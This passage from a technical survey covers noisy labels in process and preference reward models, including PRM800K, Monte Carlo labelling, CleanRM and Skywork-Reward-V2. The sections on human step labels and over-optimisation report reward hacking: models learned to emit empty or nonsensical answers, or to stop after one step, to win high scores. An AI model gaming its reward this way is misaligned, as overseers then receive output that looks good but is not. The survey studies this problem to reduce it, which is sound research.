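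In the other test, best-of-8, the reward model picks one of eight solutions to a problem and succeeds if the final answer is right.

| Source of the labels | Training samples | ProcessBench, average F1 | Best-of-8, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| LLM judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

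Human labels were clearly the best for finding errors, despite being the fewest, though their advantage was on hard problems. On GSM8K, Qwen's Monte Carlo labels gave an F1 of 74.0 and human labels gave 68.2. On the harder Omni-MATH, Monte Carlo labels gave 19.8, the judge's labels 36.1 and human labels 44.3. The reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's data rarely flagged a step as wrong. On Omni-MATH it accepted 95% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 4% of the flawed ones.

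Only the comparison between the judge and Qwen's Monte Carlo labels is controlled, because both methods labelled the same 860,000 solutions. PRM800K has different problems and solutions. Lightman and colleagues mostly selected wrong solutions that their current reward model scored highly, and only 14% of the solutions end in the right answer. They estimated that this kind of selection makes labelling 2.6 times as efficient, although they measured this with labels from a large reward model instead of people. Some of PRM800K's lead may therefore come from how its solutions were selected. ProcessBench may also favour PRM800K slightly, because its experts marked the first error, as OpenAI's labellers did.

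The comparison also puts the human labels at a disadvantage, because the machine-labelled training data probably resembled the test more closely. Qwen models wrote the 860,000 machine-labelled solutions, and Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions in the test, ProcessBench. A version of GPT-4 wrote the human-labelled solutions in PRM800K.

Comparing scores across papers is even riskier, because the base model strongly affects the score. *GPRM* (2026) lists two reward models trained on PRM800K. The one built on Qwen2.5-Math scored 56.5 on ProcessBench, while the one built on Llemma, an older mathematics model, scored 38.4. That gap is larger than the gap between human and Monte Carlo labels in the Qwen team's experiment.

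### Why best-of-8 gives a different order

Best-of-8 counts only final answers. Suppose one solution reaches the right answer through a false step, and another reaches a wrong answer through a mistake too subtle for the reward model to detect. A reward model that detects the false step will pick the second solution and fail, while one that misses it may pick the first and succeed.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often reward models detect such steps, using the 521 ProcessBench solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. On average across the four collections, the reward model trained on PRM800K detected the error in 38% of cases, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data in 4%.

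Monte Carlo labels also suit best-of-8 by design, because they estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step. That is close to what best-of-8 measures, but it differs from whether the step is correct. Zhang and colleagues found that four public reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these models were behaving much like ordinary reward models.

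The change in order could also be partly chance, since only 1.6 points separate the best and worst labels. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, ran a similar best-of-8 test three times with ten reward models. The averages all fell between 60.0% and 60.8%, while scores on a single benchmark varied by up to about two points between runs. In the Qwen team's test, majority voting, which takes the most common of the eight answers and needs no step labels, scored 66.2%, higher than all four reward models in the table.

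A reward model meant to discourage faulty reasoning needs to be tested on individual steps as well as on best-of-8, which alone would suggest that paying people to label steps is a waste of money. Wang, Li and colleagues reached a similar result in 2023, when their automatic labels beat PRM800K in a best-of-N test on MATH. They attributed this to having four times as much data and to solutions more like those in the test, and said that the effect of label noise was still undetermined. Their result is good evidence about choosing answers but shows little about finding errors.

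### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

Monte Carlo estimation can mark a wrong step as correct because a completion recovers from it by luck, while an LLM judge can do so because the argument looks plausible. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried consensus filtering, which keeps a solution only if both methods locate the first error at the same step. This kept about 40% of the 860,000 samples. Training on them gave a much better ProcessBench score than training on all the Monte Carlo labels, and about the same score as training on all the judge's labels. The best-of-8 results hardly changed.

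The filter saves training time but not labelling work, because both methods still have to label every sample. At this size it also did no better than the judge alone. The benefit was clearer at a larger scale. The Qwen team's released 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on about 1.5 million filtered samples, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, 17 points above the model trained on PRM800K. It also beat majority voting in the best-of-8 test, scoring 67.6%, and found the error in 54% of the solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

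Hard and soft labels performed about equally well on 3 million unfiltered samples, and Wang, Li and colleagues had also found little difference between them. After filtering reduced the set to 1.5 million, hard labels did substantially better on both tests. Zhang and colleagues think noise in the unfiltered data had hidden the difference.

That explanation makes sense, because the filter checks the position of the first error, which is the information in the hard labels. The hard labels that remain after filtering are mostly right. The filter improves soft labels much less. A correct step can still have a soft label of 3/8 because the completing model often fails later on, and training on that number leads the reward model to score a correct step too low. The number is also imprecise. If the true success rate is 50%, the standard error with eight completions is about 18 percentage points.

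Hard labels need a threshold for how many completions must succeed, and the most lenient threshold worked best for Zhang and colleagues. When they required more successes before marking a step correct, both scores fell, presumably because the stricter rule rejected many correct steps on hard problems. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues, however, that steps marked correct on very few successes act like reversed labels, since the successes often come from later self-correction. These findings can both be true, because a step with one success in eight may be a wrong step that the model recovered from or a correct step from which it rarely reached the answer. Leaving such steps out may be safer than giving them either label.

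### Whether machine labels have caught up

Consensus filtering relied on a judge with 72 billion parameters. More recent work tries to clean Monte Carlo labels with much smaller models, or to avoid using these labels.

In SCAN, Ding and colleagues have a model with 1.5 billion parameters attempt each problem 64 or 128 times, and keep the problems it usually solves. They treat every step of a solution with the right answer as correct, and run completions only on solutions with wrong answers. Because the true error is often slightly earlier than the apparent one, the two steps before the apparent error get soft labels. Each soft label is the model's success rate from that step divided by its success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. If the model solves a problem 80% of the time and succeeds from a particular step 60% of the time, the label is 0.75. SCAN uses about 6% of the computing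 that ordinary Monte Carlo labelling needs. A larger version of the dataset adds labels from two other models.

Xie and colleagues correct the labels in two stages. First, a 7-billion-parameter judge checks the completions that reached the right answer and discounts any that explicitly corrected the step being labelled. This raised the average ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.3. They then train a reward model, replace the labels that differ strongly from its scores with those scores, and train again. After three rounds, the score was 57.4.

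Gadetsky and colleagues train a reward model without step labels or an answer key. They take only the solutions from PRM800K and have Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct estimate how plausible each possible position of the first error is. Qwen evaluates several solutions together, which makes its estimates more reliable. They then train the reward model to find the positions with the highest combined plausibility.

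The table compares ProcessBench scores.

| Labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| SCAN, 197,000 samples | 80.9 | 65.3 | 45.9 | 44.2 | 59.1 |
| Xie and colleagues, 128,000 samples | 77.9 | 64.6 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 57.4 |
| Gadetsky and colleagues, no labels | 58.3 | 52.6 | 42.7 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Consensus filtering, 1.5 million samples | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |

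On average, cleaned Monte Carlo labels now do slightly better than PRM800K. They lead on the easier problems but are still behind on OlympiadBench. The F1 scores also don't show how many correct solutions each model rejects. On OlympiadBench, the reward model trained on human labels accepted 87% of the correct solutions, compared with 61% for Xie and colleagues' model and 48% for SCAN's, although SCAN's model found more of the errors.

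The reward model trained without labels is still well behind the others, even though it has twice as many parameters. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also reports a very low F1 for a reward model trained on pseudo-labels, and concludes that annotated steps remain particularly important for ProcessBench.

Consensus filtering now outperforms PRM800K on all four collections. This shows that plentiful, filtered machine labels can beat one particular human-labelled set from 2023, but not that they would beat human labels on the same solutions, which nobody in these studies collected. The judges have also improved. When prompted to find errors directly, the Qwen team's judge scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, and o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9. Labels from a stronger judge would probably contain far fewer mistakes.

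### Human step labels as a reward

A reward model trained on labels that are good for finding errors can still be easy to exploit. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a second reward model on PRM800K, this time with the human labels, and used each of the two models as the reward in reinforcement learning. Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations with the human-labelled reward model. With the unsupervised one, it ran to the end, at 532 iterations, with no sign of exploitation.

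When they trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, it learned to exploit both reward models. After about 30 iterations with the human-labelled one, it began to write empty or nonsensical answers, which the reward model scored highly. After about 100 iterations with the other, it wrote one sensible step and stopped.

Here the reward model with gold labels was the easier of the two to exploit. This counts against the argument that reward models need gold labels because later training exploits their errors. However, one model was trained with ordinary supervised learning and the other with reinforcement learning, and that difference, rather than the labels, may explain the result.

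## Reversed preference labels and repair with a few clean ones

People often disagree about which answer in a preference pair is better. HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, is one of the most widely used collections of such pairs. Crowdworkers compared two answers for helpfulness or harmfulness, and Anthropic deliberately gave them no strict definition of either. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (2024), Yeh, Tao and colleagues compared these choices with the scores of eight public reward models that did well on RewardBench.

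| Reward models that agreed with the human label | All pairs | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 6.8% | 8.0% |
| 1 to 3 | 18.7% | 14.2% | 30.9% |
| 4 to 7 | 37.2% | 36.6% | 38.7% |
| All 8 | 37.1% | 42.4% | 22.3% |

On about 26% of the pairs, most of the reward models gave the higher score to the answer that people had rejected.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate the noise in HH-RLHF at 39%. They used Cleanlab, which flags labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions. It flagged 48% of SHP, whose preferences are inferred from Reddit votes, but only 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 3.6% of the first HelpSteer and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, a set about harmful answers.

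The 39% estimate is probably too high. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, twice the number of pairs in its training set, so the classifier seems to have judged each answer separately. People may have chosen a bad answer because the other one was worse, and a classifier can't detect that from a single answer. The three datasets with low estimates avoid this problem because they have a rating for each answer. But a low estimate doesn't prove that the labels are good. The first HelpSteer produced the weakest reward model in the HelpSteer2 team's comparison.

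Both estimates measure disagreement between human labels and models, so neither is a human error rate. To find the causes of the disagreement, Yeh and colleagues had three people relabel 160 of the pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. In 64% of the cases where the new annotators and all eight reward models disagreed with the original label, that label was plainly wrong. In one case, a user had asked for date ideas other than board games, and the crowdworker had preferred the answer that suggested board games again.

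Mistakes caused only 2% of the disagreements among the three annotators. Most came from questions of taste (28%), different ideas of what makes an answer good (29%) or different standards for how good it must be (37%). In the harmlessness pairs, both answers were often harmful, so the original crowdworkers had to choose arbitrarily. More careful checking can correct misread answers but can't settle questions of taste, such as which of two holiday suggestions is better.

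Yeh and colleagues therefore reversed the label where all eight reward models opposed it, which Skywork-Reward-V2 later did on a much larger scale. They also removed the harmlessness pairs on which only one to three models agreed with the label. They then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the cleaned data. GPT-4o judged its answers at least as good as those of a model trained on the original data for 77 of 100 prompts. Accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but the two models seem to have been tested on different versions of the test set, so some of the gain may come from cleaner test labels.

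### What reversed labels do to the scores

Suppose people would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p = sigmoid(d), where d is the true score gap, and random errors reverse each label with probability e. The share of recorded labels that favour A is then

p′ = e + (1 − 2e)p,

and the score gap that best fits those labels is log(p′ / (1 − p′)). However much better A is, p can't exceed 1, so p′ can't exceed 1 − e. The fitted gap therefore can't exceed

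log((1 − e) / e).

| Share of labels reversed | Fitted gap when the true gap is 1 | True gap 2 | True gap 4 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.42 | 2.05 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

With 20% of labels reversed, the reward model can still distinguish a slightly better answer from a clearly better one, but it scores a clearly better answer almost the same as an overwhelmingly better one. The order within each pair stays the same as long as e is below one half, because p′ still rises with p. Best-of-N uses only the order, so random flips mainly increase the amount of data it needs, which grows with 1/(1 − 2e)².

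The order of a longer list also stays correct if people compare every pair of answers equally often, but otherwise it may not. Suppose A beats a terrible answer directly, with a true gap of 10, while B beats a mediocre answer by 4.5 and the mediocre answer beats the terrible one by 4.5. A is then better than B, because it leads the terrible answer by 10 and B leads it by 9. With 20% of labels flipped, however, A's fitted lead over the terrible answer is 1.39, while B's two fitted gaps of about 1.35 add up to 2.69, so the fit wrongly ranks B above A.

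Instance-dependent noise can reverse a ranking even when every error rate is below one half. Suppose A and B are each compared only with C, and their true rewards exceed C's by 1 and 3. If errors reverse 5% of the labels for A but 40% of those for B, perhaps because B is short and the labellers like long answers, the fitted leads are 0.89 and 0.37, so the reward model ranks A above B. More labels of the same kind would make these estimates more precise but leave the order wrong.

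If more than half the labels for some kind of pair are wrong, even the order within the pair reverses. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) simulates such noise. A small model computes a probability of reversal from each pair's features, and the experimenters reverse the label whenever that probability exceeds a threshold. The errors therefore concentrate in particular kinds of pairs.

### Training on deliberately damaged labels

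Score gaps also shrink in practice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports training Bradley-Terry reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average gap between chosen and rejected answers halved at 16% swaps for DeBERTa, a small language model, and at 33% for Gemma-2-2B, a larger one. By the formula above, a small gap should halve at 25% and a larger one sooner, so DeBERTa's result is roughly as expected. Gemma's gap halved at a higher swap rate than the formula predicts, perhaps because training ended before the model had fully fitted the clean labels.

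The damage was much harder to see in accuracy, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped. DeBERTa still got more than 61% of pairs right with 30% swapped. The correlation between answer length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Labels that are half swapped contain no information about quality, yet the reward model still tends to score longer answers higher. *PaTaRM* (2025) also reports that the best accuracy of a Bradley-Terry model falls steadily as more labels are swapped.

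Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, corrupted graded labels instead. In the version of HelpSteer2 they used, labels from −3 to +3 show which answer is better and by how much. Their reward model learns to score answers and also learns the boundaries between grades. They replaced some labels with a grade drawn at random from all seven and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the result. A random grade favours the wrong answer three times in seven, so fewer than half of the replaced labels are reversed.

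| Labels replaced at random | Of which now favour the wrong answer (share of all labels) | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | about 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | about 21% | 75.7% |
| 75% | about 32% | 72.2% |
| 100% | about 43% | 53.2% |

Randomising half the labels therefore lowered overall accuracy by 8.6 points. Accuracy on reasoning fell by 18.5 points and on safety by only 1.9, perhaps because safety pairs tend to have a more obvious answer. On RM-Bench, the harder benchmark, overall accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

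Moving labels up or down by one grade did very little harm. Accuracy was 84.6% even when Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label. They call this systematic noise, but each label was equally likely to move in either direction, and one step can turn a slight preference into a tie but never reverse it. The result therefore suggests that annotators needn't be precise about how much better an answer is, but not that a reward model can withstand a consistent bias. Accuracy in the runs with one-grade shifts varied between 80.8% and 84.6% with no clear trend, so the drop to 80.4% with a quarter of labels randomised could be partly chance.

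### Leaving out labels that don't fit

A developer who suspects errors can try to remove them without buying any clean labels. Pan and colleagues' method, SelectiveRM, looks for labels that conflict with those of similar answers. It represents each answer as a vector, with similar texts close together. It then uses optimal transport to match the recorded labels with the reward model's current predictions, minimizing the total difference between the matched texts and between each label and its matched prediction. SelectiveRM has to match only a fraction of the data, equal to one minus Cleanlab's noise estimate, so the labels that fit worst drop out of training.

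Such a comparison reveals scattered errors but not consistent ones. If a labeller overrates every long answer of a certain kind, the neighbouring labels all have the same error, so the comparison finds little mismatch. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that noise resembling a genuine pattern may defeat the method. They treated their test datasets, HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, as reliable because Cleanlab flagged few labels in them, but Cleanlab is also likely to miss consistent errors.

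### Using a small clean set to correct a large noisy one

Clean labels can reveal consistent errors, at least in principle. In a later paper by the same group, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a few to estimate how unreliable each noisy label is. The method applies to single answers labelled good (1) or bad (0), not to pairs. Each answer x has two error rates:

- μ(x) is the chance that a truly good answer has the label "bad".
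- ν(x) is the chance that a truly bad answer has the label "good".

Two rates are necessary because a labeller can be strict about one kind of answer and lenient about another. A small neural network predicts both rates from the text. To train it, CleanRM first uses the predicted rates to convert each recorded label r into an estimate of the true one:

estimated label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

Suppose that, for some kind of answer, 20% of truly good answers are recorded as "bad" (μ) and 10% of truly bad ones as "good" (ν). A recorded "good" then becomes 0.9/0.7 = 1.29, and a recorded "bad" becomes −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. These values fall outside the range 0 to 1, but they average to the true label. Up to rounding, the average is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for a truly good answer and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 for a truly bad one.

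CleanRM then matches the estimated labels with the clean ones by optimal transport. The penalty for a match is low only if both the texts and the labels are similar, and training adjusts the predicted rates to lower the total penalty. If many answers labelled "good" resemble answers that the clean set marks as bad, raising ν for answers of that kind lowers the total. Matching the labels alone could get the overall share of good answers right while changing labels that were already correct.

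The reward model then trains on all the noisy labels with a corrected loss. Let L₁ be the ordinary loss for an answer if its label is "good", and L₀ the loss if its label is "bad". CleanRM replaces them with

- for a recorded "good": [(1 − ν)L₁ − μL₀] / (1 − μ − ν)
- for a recorded "bad": [(1 − μ)L₀ − νL₁] / (1 − μ − ν)

The correction is unbiased, meaning that the average corrected loss equals the loss with the true label. This is easy to check for a truly good answer, which has the label "good" with probability 1 − μ and "bad" with probability μ. Weighting the two lines by these probabilities gives −(1 − μ)μL₀ from the first and +μ(1 − μ)L₀ from the second, so the L₀ terms cancel. What remains is

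L₁ × [(1 − μ)(1 − ν) − μν] / (1 − μ − ν) = L₁,

because the expression in square brackets simplifies to 1 − μ − ν.

Suppose the reward model gives a truly good answer an 80% chance of being good, so that L₁ is 0.223 and L₀ is 1.609. With the same error rates as before, the corrected losses are −0.173 for a recorded "good" and 1.807 for a recorded "bad". Their weighted average is 0.8 × (−0.173) + 0.2 × 1.807 = 0.223, which equals the loss with the true label. Without the correction, the average would be 0.500, and training would push the model to be less confident than it should be.

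The guarantee holds only if the predicted rates are correct and μ + ν is below 1 for every answer. If both rates equal e, then e must be below one half, the same threshold as in Angluin and Laird's analysis. CleanRM therefore can't repair labels on a kind of answer that the labeller usually gets wrong, even if the clean set shows these errors. Close to the threshold, dividing by a small number makes the corrected losses very large and training less stable.

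### How well the correction works

Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, after converting each dataset's ratings to good or bad. They set aside 5% of the training data as the clean set and reversed some of the labels in the rest. The chance of a reversal depended on the score a preliminary reward model had given the answer. They did not change the test labels.

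The table compares CleanRM with ordinary training and with TrainRef, the best of 20 other methods. The measure is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

| Dataset | No correction | SelectiveRM (no clean labels) | TrainRef (clean labels) | CleanRM (clean labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.286 | 0.291 | 0.343 |
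| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.458 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.769 | 0.771 | 0.803 |

CleanRM was best on all three datasets, but SelectiveRM achieved 75% to 89% of the same improvement without any clean labels. Most of the benefit therefore came from handling noise, and the clean labels added less. When Pan and colleagues made CleanRM use a single error rate for all answers, R² fell to 0.100 on HelpSteer, 0.423 on UltraFeedback and 0.689 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A correction that assumes uniform noise can thus miss much of the problem, as PGFC did with wrong answers in mathematics.

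The comparison lacks a reward model trained only on the clean 5%. If the datasets were as large as in the SelectiveRM paper, that 5% would be about 1,400 answers for HelpSteer, 4,900 for UltraFeedback and 5,900 for PKU-SafeRLHF. The experiments started from an existing reward model, which already scored many good answers above bad ones. A few thousand clean labels might have been enough to adapt it without any noisy data.

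On UltraFeedback, the gains levelled off at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the training data. Extra clean labels made almost no difference when 5% of the noisy labels were wrong, but a clear difference when 15% were. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they added little when 20% were wrong, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the noisy data becoming the bottleneck.

They also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF for reinforcement learning, and tested the resulting language models with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The table shows the share of replies that DeepSeek-V4 Flash judged safe.

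| Model and test | No correction | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | 66.5% | 74.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, FFT | 28.7% | 44.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, DAN | 59.5% | 67.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | 52.2% | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FFT | 39.9% | 55.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DAN | 46.3% | 54.0% | 57.5% |

These are large gains for fairly small improvements in R². But a refusal counts as safe, and none of the three tests would penalise a model for refusing harmless requests too. The researchers trained for only 20 steps to avoid over-optimisation, so the results don't show whether the corrected reward model would remain reliable over longer training.

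The larger uncertainty is whether the method works on real errors. The simulated noise varied from answer to answer, as CleanRM assumes, but real labellers may be wrong more often than right about a whole class of answers. Pan and colleagues leave the extension to pairs for future work, although most reward models learn from pairs. The "clean" labels are only labels without added noise. GPT-4 made UltraFeedback's ratings, so in that experiment a small set of silver labels repaired a larger silver set with added noise.

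### Optimising against a flawed reward model

Errors in a reward model matter more when answers are optimized harder for its scores. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in a simulation with a "gold" reward model as the judge. They trained a smaller reward model on the gold model's preferences, then either selected answers that scored highly on the smaller model or trained a model to produce them. The smaller model's scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and then fell. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that DPO deteriorates in a similar way, although it trains no separate reward model.

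For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score roughly follows

gain = d(α − βd), with d = √(log N − (N − 1)/N),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when d = α/(2β). If the peak is at N = 100, for example, choosing from 10,000 answers loses about a quarter of the gain. The judge was simulated, a caveat that, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, carries over to any conclusion about deployed systems.

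Random error alone need not cause such a fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance. Picking the highest-scoring of N answers then improves true quality, on average, by half as much as the score suggests, so quality does not decline as N grows. A decline requires errors that can become very large, or errors that favour worse answers, such as a preference for length that rewards padding. A reward model trained on a moderate share of randomly flipped labels may therefore be safer to optimise than one trained on labels with fewer but consistent errors.

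*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how much additional data helps. It uses a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold standard and trains reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. A formula based on √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, fits the results well, with or without noisy labels. √(log M) grows very slowly, increasing by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The noise was fairly mild, since labels were always more likely to be right than wrong, though errors were more common when two answers had similar gold scores.

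Changing the reward model can help without better labels. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, built one that adds up a small number of non-negative factors and allows for uncertainty about each. On pairs from RM-Bench in which the worse answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data. In best-of-N, stronger selection made the ordinary model's choices worse by the gold standard, but not the new model's. With 40% of labels reversed, the new model performed about as well as the ordinary one did with 10% to 20% reversed.

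Afsharrad and colleagues report a similar benefit from graded labels. Their reward model made 282 errors on RewardBench, against 433 for a model that ignored the grades, and the average score gap on wrongly ranked pairs fell from 3.8 to 0.5. The drop in errors is good evidence, but the smaller gaps are hard to interpret. The method discourages large boundaries between grades, which may shrink all the scores, and the scale of the scores doesn't affect which response best-of-N picks.

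### When the more accurate reward model teaches less

Cleaner labels usually make a reward model more accurate, but a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better language model. Accuracy measures only whether the reward model ranks answers correctly, not how far apart it scores them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that reinforcement learning by policy gradient, which adjusts the language model in proportion to the rewards its answers receive, is slow when those rewards vary little.

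Suppose a language model gives three answers to a prompt equally often. One reward model scores them, from worst to best, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which ranks all three pairs correctly. Another scores them 0.2, 0 and 1, which misorders the two worse answers but clearly identifies the best. Although the second reward model is less accurate, training with it pushes the language model much more strongly towards the best answer. This advantage depends on how often the language model produces that answer. If it almost never does, the second reward model mostly scores the two answers it misorders. The paper proves that different starting models can therefore need different reward models.

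Randomly flipped labels can halve the gaps between a reward model's scores while barely reducing its accuracy, as in *Aligning to Illusions*. An ordinary policy gradient would then learn more slowly. GRPO largely cancels a uniform shrinkage because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, but it can't restore the difference between a good answer and an excellent one once both score close to the upper limit. A developer comparing two sets of labels would therefore learn more from a short reinforcement learning run with each resulting reward model than from the models' benchmark accuracy.

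## Skywork-Reward-V2: a reward model trained mostly on machine labels

Skywork-Reward-V2 is the strongest challenge to the rule that reward models need gold training data. It is a series of eight open reward models from Skywork AI, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes training them on 26 million preference pairs, of which people had verified fewer than 500,000. The 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The ICLR conference accepted the paper in 2026 under the title *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

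The improvement comes mainly from the data, since all the models use the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A reward model trained on Skywork's data from a small base model, Gemma 2 2B, averaged 74.0, while another team's reward model on the same base scored 65.8.

Training with an accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better language model, so the team also tested theirs in reinforcement learning. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks before this training. It reached 40.9 with the new 8-billion-parameter reward model and 34.4 with an older Skywork model more than three times as large.

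Human labels were still important for testing the reward model, giving examples to the language models that did most of the labelling, and training a second reward model that helped filter the data.

### Forty million public pairs

The full collection, SynPref-40M, has 40 million pairs from more than 40 public datasets. Machines wrote the prompts or answers in over 99% of them. The team first tried generating new answers to the collected prompts but found this too expensive at this scale, so it kept the existing answers and concentrated on the labels.

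The public labels were a poor starting point. A reward model trained on all the popular public datasets together averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from training on the best one alone. Training only on NVIDIA's human-labelled HelpSteer3 gave 68.2, and training only on the harmlessness and red-teaming pairs from HH-RLHF gave the lowest score, 44.8.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs to their seed set of about 80,000, and the resulting reward model was no better than one trained on the seed set alone. Random errors can hardly explain this, because even with 40% of the labels reversed at random, 12 million pairs should have been as useful as about 480,000 clean ones, six times the seed set. Either many of the errors were systematic, or the extra pairs added little to what the model could learn from the seed set.

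### Stage one: training on silver, testing on gold

Stage one ran for eight rounds and collected about a million pairs. Before anyone judged a pair, language models wrote a short description of it, giving the task type, whether the choice was objective, how controversial it was, what a user would want from a good answer, and a guideline for judging that pair. People who checked 500 of these descriptions agreed with the task type in 96% of cases and with the objectivity rating in 87%.

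Each round then had three steps:

1. The team trained a reward model on the silver pairs and kept the version that was most accurate on the gold pairs.
2. For each gold pair, it retrieved unverified pairs with similar prompts and descriptions, taking more of them where the reward model had done badly.
3. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in their prompts as examples.

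The number of pairs to retrieve, k, depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the answer people preferred:

- if p ≤ 0.5, k = 8
- if p > 0.5, k = 8(1 − p), rounded up

If the reward model scores the preferred answer at 2 and the other at 1, p is about 0.73. Then 8 × 0.27 is about 2.2, which the team rounds up to retrieve three similar pairs. The team retrieves eight pairs when the model's prediction is wrong, four when it is barely correct, and one when it is confidently correct (p = 0.95). New labels therefore go mostly to the kinds of pairs that the reward model gets wrong. RLTHF, a method discussed later, sends hard pairs to people instead of language models.

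The team gave each labelling model the two answers in random order and up to eight gold examples. They sampled several judgments from each model, took the consensus, and then combined the results across models to reduce the influence of any one model's bias. The gold examples can also correct a bias that all the models share, which voting can't do. If every model favours the longer answer, a few similar pairs in which people chose the shorter one may change the result.

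The released reward models were probably trained on some gold labels, though far fewer than silver ones. The paper's description of the method says they were trained on silver and validated on gold, but the "filtered" training data in the ablations combines the two.

### What a gold label cost

A written protocol required annotators to check facts with a search engine and run code with a language model. They could also consult the best available chatbots, but they could not simply adopt a chatbot's verdict and remained responsible for the final choice. Language models judged many of the objective answers right or wrong in advance to save time, so a good share of the gold labels began as machine proposals, which people can accept too readily.

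The annotators also gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide on. This made the labels more reliable but left relatively few questions of taste in the gold set.

Liu and colleagues say only that the gold set has fewer than 500,000 pairs, and the true number may be much smaller. Fewer than 20 people, including some of the authors, made 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the reported 10 to 70 cents each, these would have cost between $8,000 and $84,000. Liu and colleagues don't report the total hours worked, but at 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair, the annotations could have taken anywhere from about 200 to 10,000 hours.

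The appendix also suggests how to spend $50,000. It assumes that a gold label costs 50 cents, a stage-one silver label 5 cents and a stage-two pair 1 cent. One suggested split is 50,000 gold labels, 500,000 silver labels and several million stage-two pairs. But the gold and silver labels alone would use up the $50,000, so the stage-two pairs would put the plan tens of thousands of dollars over budget.

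### Stage two: filtering with two reward models

Stage two processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. None of the original labels on these pairs came from people, because the team had put all the human-labelled public pairs into stage one.

One filter compared each pair's existing label with the prediction of the best reward model from stage one. If the two matched, the pair stayed unchanged. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again, with gold examples in their prompts as before.

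The other filter used a reward model trained only on gold labels. A pair passed if this model agreed with its existing label and either the best stage-one model or the language models agreed too. About 5 million pairs passed this filter without needing new labels. Of the 40 million pairs, 26 million remained after stage two.

A reward model may keep the labels that match its own mistakes, and the next model would then learn those mistakes. To test for this, the team had people judge random samples of the pairs that different filters kept or reversed.

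| Filter | People agreed with the kept label | People agreed with the reversed label |
|---|---|---|
| Two older Skywork reward models | 71% | 60% |
| Best stage-one model (mostly or entirely silver) | 78% | 79% |
| Gold-trained model | 84% | 88% |
| Best stage-one and gold-trained models together | 86% | 92% |

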